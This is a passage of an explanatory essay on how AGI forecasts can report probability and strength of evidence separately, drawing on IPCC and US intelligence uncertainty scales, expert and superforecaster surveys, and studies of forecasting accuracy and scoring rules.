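A numerical probability shows how probable the speaker thinks an outcome is, but not how much evidence supports that estimate, as with the coin that nobody had tossed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, and the American intelligence agencies have rules for reporting the two separately.

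The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out seven terms for likelihood. So does Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

| IPCC term | Probability | Directive 203 term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
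| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

Neither scale includes "possible", and the two define some of their shared words differently. Peter's 60 percent for AGI by 2040 would be "about as likely as not" in a climate report and "likely" in an intelligence report. The IPCC prefers that authors give the probability without these terms when they have enough information. Its guidance also cites evidence that readers may interpret the terms differently depending on how serious they think the consequences would be. This is a particular problem for AGI because people disagree so much about what it would do.

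The IPCC's second scale has five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by judging how good and consistent the evidence is and how far the experts agree. The guidance says not to read these levels as probabilities. Readers of the previous assessment had good reason to do so, because the IPCC's *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment* defined "high confidence" as about an 8 out of 10 chance of being correct. That was almost the same as "likely", which it defined as a probability of 66 to 90 percent. The IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), which compares the old approach with the new one, lists a clearer distinction between the measures as one of the goals of the revision.

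Two of the IPCC's other rules suit AGI forecasts well. The IPCC tells authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. It also tells them to rate the certainty of each finding separately when one depends on another, which for AGI means rating possibility and timing separately.

Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so they can't write "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely". The rule came from experience with the directive's 2007 version, which required confidence levels without defining them, according to a National Intelligence University paper (2024, written about five years earlier). Agencies mostly agreed on high, moderate and low, but disagreed about the criteria. All of them emphasized the quality of the sources most, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty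 of the question or the chance that an enemy was deceiving them. Senior officials' questions showed that sentences containing both measures confused them.

The 2015 edition introduced the separation, but the university's paper reports that the confusion continued. This may be partly because of the concepts themselves, since the same facts affect both measures. The paper illustrates this with two invented reports. In the first, analysts judge with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, which makes sense. In the second, they judge with low confidence that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, which the paper calls nonsensical.

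The second report is nonsense because an invasion on any given day is rare, so nobody could be almost certain of one without excellent evidence. "Sylvania almost certainly won't invade tomorrow" would need much less evidence. Forecasts of AGI also differ in how much evidence they need. Joan's 5 percent is close to what Davidson's method gives without any evidence from actual AI systems. Peter's 60 percent needs strong evidence, so he can't reasonably give that estimate while admitting he has hardly any evidence.

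The two organisations also treat weak evidence differently. If the evidence for a finding is limited and experts disagree, the IPCC's guidance tells authors to describe both without giving a likelihood. The question of whether AGI will arrive by 2040 would probably fall into that category. Directive 203 tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements merely to reduce the risk of being wrong. The second policy seems better for AGI, because people have to make plans anyway, but it works only if forecasters also say how weak the evidence is.

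### "Never" as an answer

Researchers who survey AI experts have had to decide how to handle respondents who doubt that AGI will ever exist. In 2006, the organisers of a conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary asked when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. "Never" was one of the available answers, and 50 of the 123 respondents (41 percent) chose it. Another 41 percent chose "more than 50 years".

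*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) published these results, which can't show how strongly anyone doubted that such machines were possible. Someone who gave the machines a 40 percent chance of ever existing and someone who gave them no chance might both have chosen "never". The wording of the question also mattered a great deal. Only 14 percent of those who answered said "never" when asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought on a machine.

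Müller and Bostrom's own survey, from 2012 and 2013, used a better design. They asked respondents to name the years by which there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents could tick "never" for any of the three. Of the about 550 people they asked, 170 responded.

| Chance that such machines exist | Median year | Ticked "never" |
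|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2 people (1.2%) |
| 50% | 2040 | 7 people (4.1%) |
| 90% | 2075 | 28 people (16.5%) |

A tick in the last row means that the respondent's probability never reaches 90 percent, however long the wait, not that the respondent thinks such machines are impossible. Read literally, the ticks show that only two people put the probability that such machines would ever exist below 10 percent, seven put it below 50 percent and 28 below 90 percent. Anyone who named a year in the last row must, if consistent, have been at least 90 percent sure that humans can build such machines.

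Not all the respondents who named a year seem to have been convinced that such machines are possible. When another question asked which research approaches might contribute most to building them, 17.8 percent, about 30 people, ticked "no method will ever contribute". Only seven people ticked "never" for a 50 percent chance, so most of the 30 must either have named a year or skipped the question. The sample was also unusual, because 72 of the responses came from people who had attended conferences on AGI, a field whose members generally believe in its goal.

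Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. This hardly affects the 50 percent row, but it matters for the 90 percent row. If all 170 people answered, 142 named a year and 28 said "never." The median of the 142 dates falls between the 71st and 72nd earliest. Counting the "never" answers as later than any date would move it to between the 85th and 86th. So 2075 is the median among people who thought a 90 percent chance would come eventually, and it is too early for the group as a whole.

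Every date in the survey was also conditional, because Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. If someone gives such machines a 50 percent chance by 2040 on that assumption, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a disruption that would rule them out by then, her overall probability is 45 percent. For later questions, they asked respondents to assume that the machines would exist at some point. The median respondent gave a 75 percent chance that, within 30 years after that, machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. A respondent could give that answer even if she thought the first machines were very unlikely.

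### 80 percent before 2100, and 2050 if so

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered one question about whether most of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and another about the year, supposing that they do. The Forecasting Research Institute reported these medians:

| | Before 2100 | Year, if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 80% | 2050 |
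| Superforecasters | 80% | 2047 |

Superforecasters are people selected for their accuracy in scored forecasting tournaments. The median expert gave a 75 percent chance that human-built AI will arrive by 2065, assuming it arrives at all.

Neither the 80 percent nor the 2050 measures belief that humans can build AGI. An expert who trusts the panel's judgement should be at least 80 percent confident that they can, and could be more confident, because people may be able to build AGI but fail to do so, or to run it cheaply enough, before 2100. The year is even less informative about possibility, because experts choose it on the assumption that AGI arrives. Someone who thinks there is a 1 percent chance of AGI this century could still answer 2050. To measure belief in possibility, the institute would need to ask a third question, such as how probable it is that humans could build AGI with unlimited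 time.

If one expert gives both these answers, that expert's probability of arrival by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. For a group, multiplying the medians can give the wrong result, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. The table shows two invented groups of three experts. Both groups have a median of 80 percent for arrival before 2100, and a median of 50 percent for arrival by 2050 if it happens before 2100.

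| | Before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Group 2 | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |

The median in the last column is 30 percent for the first group and 47.5 percent for the second. The true figure for the whole panel could be above or below 40 percent, and only the individual answers would show which.

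The headline "Experts expect AGI by 2050" would also be wrong, since the rough probability by then is below 50 percent. The overall probability reaches 50 percent when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 percent, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the panel's 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, which suggests a date around 2057.

Medians also don't show how much the experts disagree. An earlier report on the same panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), divided the variation in forecasts into each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts. Across all the questions asked by then, each accounted for roughly half. A median of 50 percent can come from a hundred people who are all unsure, or from two equally large groups who are confident of opposite answers.

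The 2026 question about the panel's majority does avoid a mistake from the year before. In 2025 the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. It then reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, as a critic noticed in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). The two can differ, because a forecaster who was sure that exactly a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid" should have answered 25 percent, even though she saw no chance that most of them would choose it. The institute revised both the report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, according to a comment under the post.

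### A statement that keeps the judgements apart

Joan can use these practices to say what she thinks about AGI without leaving her audience to guess. From Directive 203 she can take the rule that analysts should name indicators that would change their judgement, and explain how it differs from what they said before. The IPCC's guidance suggests giving the chance of an outcome together with the chance of its opposite, since people react differently to a 10 percent chance of dying and a 90 percent chance of surviving. Her statement might read:

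> By AGI I mean software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. I don't think any system met that definition in October 2026. I am 99 percent sure that humans can build AGI, given enough time, because brains are physical objects and, as far as anyone knows, a computer can in principle reproduce what physical objects do. The systems of 2026 also suggest that people can find programs with a wide range of abilities. I reached this figure from arguments rather than from counting cases. I would lower it if experiments showed that thinking depends on a process that no computer can simulate, but slow progress would hardly change it. I think there is a 5 percent chance that somebody will have built AGI by the end of 2040. I started with about 4 percent, from a rough estimate of how long ambitious technologies take, and raised it slightly this year because AI systems did better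 than I expected on unfamiliar problems. The evidence for my 2040 estimate is thin, and some well-informed people give much higher ones. I would raise it to 20 percent if, by the end of 2030, a single system could learn any desk job from the training that a new employee gets, and then do the job as well as the employee. I think there is a 10 percent chance of that. If it doesn't happen, I will lower my estimate to about 3 percent.

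Peter can check whether the last paragraph is consistent. A 10 percent chance that Joan's estimate will rise to 20 percent contributes 2 percentage points to her total of 5. The other 3 points must come from the remaining 90 percent of cases, so her estimate in those cases should be 3/0.9, or about 3.3 percent. If she had given the indicator a 50 percent chance, it would have contributed 10 points, twice her whole estimate, and she would have made the same kind of mistake as the optimist in Hickman's example.

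Peter could endorse the first two paragraphs as written. He would have to replace the rest, starting with his 60 percent estimate and why he thinks recent systems are such strong evidence about timing. He would also have to name something that would lower his estimate, such as three years in which developers kept spending more but their systems got no better at unfamiliar work.

If 2040 ends without AGI, both of them should also lower their 99 percent confidence that humans can build it, though by different amounts. Joan put the chance of no AGI by 2040 at 95 percent, including 1 point for the possibility that humans can't build it. Her doubt should therefore rise to 1/95, or 1.05 percent. Peter put the chance at 40 percent, including the same 1 point, so his doubt should rise to 1/40, or 2.5 percent. He would still be 97.5 percent sure that humans can build AGI.

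## How forecasts of AI have scored

Nobody can score Joan's 5 percent or Peter's 60 percent until 2040. But researchers have scored well over a hundred thousand other forecasts, most about politics and a small number about AI.

### What made political forecasters accurate

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, began a tournament in which five university teams competed to forecast world events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, produced the best forecasts in both of the first two years while running experiments on its volunteers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes those experiments.

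The volunteers gave probabilities for 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. They could change their forecasts until a question closed, which took 102 days on average. In the first year the project randomly assigned about 1,600 people to groups. Some got 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to look for reference classes, average several estimates and guard against overconfidence. Others got a different kind of training or none. Some worked alone and others in teams that shared information. After a year the project formed five elite teams from its most accurate 2 percent, the 60 people who became the first superforecasters.

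The project's Brier scores add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so they run from 0 to 2. Somebody who answers 50 percent to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The averages below are from the second year, for questions that stayed open at least a month.

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
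| In a team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training helped a little and teamwork helped more. The superforecasters did far better than everyone else, but the project had picked them for their accuracy and then given them accurate teammates, so the table doesn't show how much each advantage contributed. Luck is a poor explanation of their success, because lucky forecasters would have fallen back towards the average in the second year, and the superforecasters didn't.

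Everyone was less accurate when forecasting further ahead. In the first week of a question, superforecasters were only about as accurate as untrained people working alone were in the last week. The end of 2040 is roughly fifty times as far away as the closing date of an average question was. The volunteers were also above average in intelligence and political knowledge, according to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), which studied 743 of them.

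### Did citing a comparison class help?

Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the training experiment for four years and analyzed between 213 and 399 people each year. The training took at most an hour. It improved average Brier scores by 10, 12, 6 and 7 percent in the four years. In the first year, trained people scored 0.38 and untrained people 0.42.

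In the fourth year, trained forecasters who explained a forecast could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used. One was "comparison classes", another name for reference classes. Chang and colleagues then compared the forecasts' scores, adjusted for the difficulty of each question. A lower score means a more accurate forecast.

| Principle ticked | Explanations | Average adjusted score |
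|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 580 | 0.17 |
| Mathematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
| Hunting for the right information | 2,992 | 0.38 |
| Post-mortem analysis | 88 | 1.04 |
| None | 2,087 | 0.37 |
| (Untrained forecasters, no boxes) | 6,622 | 0.49 |

In an analysis of all ten principles together, only comparison classes had a statistically significant link to better scores. Post-mortems probably had a poor result only because people write them after a forecast has gone wrong.

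A similar explanation could apply to comparison classes. Nobody assigned forecasters to use them, and they may have ticked that box mostly on questions where a good class was easy to find, such as whether a long-serving leader would lose office in a given year. Those questions may also be easier to answer well, in ways that the adjustment misses when forecasters choose their own questions. The analysis also treated every explanation as independent, although the same people wrote many of them. The randomised experiment therefore shows that the training as a whole works, but the tick boxes only suggest that comparison classes are a large part of the reason.

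This somewhat supports Davidson's decision to start from reference classes, but it doesn't help him choose among them. For AGI, that choice changed the estimate by a factor of about fifty.

### Ninety-five predictions of AI

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, a study of 95 predictions, some from the 1950s, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like old predictions that had already failed.

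The comparison of experts with non-experts, which people still cite, seems to have been a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported in 2016 that it came from a spreadsheet error, and that Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it sounds, because a prediction can have failed by 2012 only if it named a date before then. Somebody who said in 1970 that AI would take a century could not appear among the failures. Still, people have long predicted that AI would arrive in about twenty years, which is a good reason to want more than an expert's word for a date. Most of these predictions can't be given a Brier score because they came without probabilities.

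### Superforecasters and experts on AI, 2022 to 2025

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity and related trends. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Four of them concerned AI benchmarks or competitions, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

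| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these are the probabilities of progress at least as fast as what occurred, a well-calibrated group should average about 50 percent over many questions, because progress should outrun its median forecast about half the time. Both groups averaged well below that, and the superforecasters were further below. However, language models improved faster than people expected in 2022, which affected all four questions, so the four misses aren't separate pieces of evidence.

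Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to be optimistic about it, and the AI experts happened to be in a field that moved quickly. If so, their better results on AI don't show that they understood it better.

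On the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which simple rules predict well. To apply the trend rule to AGI, a forecaster would need a measure on which AI systems are improving and an agreed score that counts as AGI.

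### Forecasts made a year ahead

The forecasts of 2022 underestimated AI, but a later survey had better results. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 respondents in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
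|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The respondents forecast benchmarks well and revenue badly. Epoch AI notes that the survey gave them an out-of-date revenue figure as a starting point, but even from the right figure, the two- to threefold growth that many of them expected would have produced at most $19.2 billion. They were also forecasting over a shorter period than the participants of 2022, and those who answered after OpenAI announced o3 knew that the best score on FrontierMath had already jumped from 2 to 24 percent. The respondents were hardly typical,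 and they underestimated revenue even though half of them expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030.

*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted a best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one quarter's problems, matching the forecast for 2030. The institute says that the question will therefore resolve at 33 percent or higher.

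The experts' forecast was too low, but the error is smaller than it looks. A commenter under the post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14 percent amounts to about two problems. At the time of the survey, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A model with a 14 percent chance on each problem would solve five or more about 5 percent of the time, and developers release many models, so luck may have contributed. This one result is weak evidence of how badly the panel judges AI in general.

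### How the AGI dates have moved

Forecasters have mostly moved their AGI dates earlier as these results came in. In the RAND review that language models drafted, Sarma and colleagues report this shift in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. In the survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. The survey's paper, by Katja Grace and colleagues, confirms this figure and RAND's statement that the median date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. But the survey took place in 2023, so it can't show how researchers reacted to the systems of 2026.

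The review also states that dates on Metaculus moved from about fifty years away to about five, counted from 2025. Metaculus's list of questions on 26 July 2026 was roughly consistent with this, giving August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Each question has its own criteria, so neither date is a forecast for AGI as defined here. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its dates had moved only slightly earlier. Its model forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

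When forecasters move their dates for AGI earlier, they have learned something, because time passing without AGI would by itself move the dates later. For example, someone using the calendar-year version of Davidson's method, with a first-year chance of 1/300, would have had a median date of 2383 at the end of 2020. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026 and she considers no other evidence, her median will be 2395.

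The movement doesn't show that the new dates are right, though. The 13-year move in one survey is also no reason to expect another, because a forecaster who expects next year's evidence to bring her date forward should bring it forward now. Sarma and colleagues think the signal is stronger because several independent methods agree, but the methods aren't very independent. Survey respondents, Metaculus users and model builders all watch the same AI systems and read one another's forecasts.

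### What would count as AGI arriving

Sarma and colleagues also say that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration against. To resolve a forecast about AGI, somebody has to decide whether AGI has arrived. The 2022 tournament left this to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote with Shulman about the difficulty of AI. It asked whether he would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and domain experts 9 percent.

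That question will be resolved, but we will learn very little from the most likely answer, which is that Bostrom does not affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that outcome 99 percent and the experts gave it 91 percent, so by Bayes's rule it would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or 1.09 to 1. If he does affirm it, the result would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a person could accept their forecast of Bostrom's opinion and still deny that AGI had arrived.

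People also dispute whether AI has reached milestones much narrower than AGI. ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares AI systems with human forecasters. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on it by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result.) In July the institute reported that AI had already matched superforecasters. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, objected that the forecasters had been told the market price on questions taken from prediction markets. Of the 527 human and machine forecasters tested by 11 August, none did reliably better than that price after allowing for the number of tests. If Dominus is right, a system could get close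 to the top of this part of the benchmark by copying the price. This disagreement arose even though a published table records ForecastBench scores every night, and there is no such table for AGI.

### Does skill on short questions carry over?

So far the data show no link between people's accuracy on short questions and their views of AGI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 expected faster progress on benchmarks than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected a longer wait did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. If later data showed a link, the scores could still help Joan and Peter.

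One reason is that two people can agree about next year's benchmarks and disagree about what benchmarks measure. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects machines that can do everything to take much longer. Much of their disagreement is over how much progress towards such machines a high score indicates. Joan could have forecast every benchmark in the table perfectly and still kept her estimate of 5 percent.

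The 2022 tournament compared participants' short-run accuracy with their beliefs about catastrophe, not about the arrival of AGI. Correlations between accuracy and estimates of various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were on both sides of the debate about these risks, so following them would not settle it. These results aren't evidence that short-run skill fails to carry over to long-run forecasts, since nobody knows yet which of the long-run estimates are good.

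Peter can fairly say that people who expected slow progress in 2022 were wrong, and that some of them gave AGI by 2030 only a 1 percent chance. Their error is a reason to trust their low estimate less. But it adds little evidence for his 60 percent if he has already counted the abilities of 2026 systems, because those abilities are what surprised the forecasters.

### The forecaster who never goes below 1 percent

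Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small probabilities. They were criticizing estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI, but their argument applies to scoring forecasts in general.

They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them exactly. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that she reports 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. How many forecasts would it take for F to have a 95 percent chance of a better average score than G?

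Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. If an event happens, a forecast of 90 percent scores −0.11 and a forecast of 1 percent scores −4.6. Higher is better, and a forecast of zero for something that happens scores minus infinity. Write ε for G's floor, here 0.01. The calculation has three steps:

1. G differs from F only when the true probability is below ε, which is the case for 1 question in 100.
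2. On those questions she loses about ε/4 on average, or 0.0025. Over all questions her average loss is therefore ε²/4, or 0.000025.
3. Scores vary from question to question by far more than this, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Averaging over N questions shrinks the noise only in proportion to √N, so N has to be enormous before such a small gap shows.

Narayanan and Kapoor estimate N at around a hundred million, using the rule that it grows like 1/ε⁴. Including the constants that this rule omits gives about two billion. Under the Brier score, the average loss is even smaller, about ε³/3, and N is on the order of a trillion. They conclude that nobody could detect such a forecaster from her record.

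This is true of the test they describe, but a better test would need far fewer questions. If F and G answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99 questions out of 100, and most of the noise would cancel. About 100,000 questions would then be enough under either rule. If the organisers asked only about events with a true chance below 1 percent, about 1,000 would be enough. And if every event had a one in a million chance, 300 independent questions would be evidence against G's forecast, because almost certainly none of the events would happen. If her 1 percent were right, the chance of seeing none would be only 5 percent (0.99³⁰⁰).

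So the arithmetic is a smaller obstacle than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. A bigger one is their doubt that skill at ordinary forecasts carries over to extinction. Their example is a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. Her record on elections is no reason to believe her. Similarly, 300 questions about rare storms and bank failures might reveal G's habit, but the results would be little evidence of whether G is wrong about extinction.

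Very few questions would be enough to test Joan and Peter's disagreement, because it isn't about tiny probabilities. Suppose Joan gave 5 percent, and Peter 60, to each of several independent events just like the arrival of AGI by 2040. Each event that didn't happen would favour Joan's estimate by 95 to 40, and four that didn't happen would favour it by about 32 to 1. A single event that did happen would favour Peter's by 12 to 1. But AGI can arrive only once, and nobody has found even four other events that both of them would accept as similar enough.
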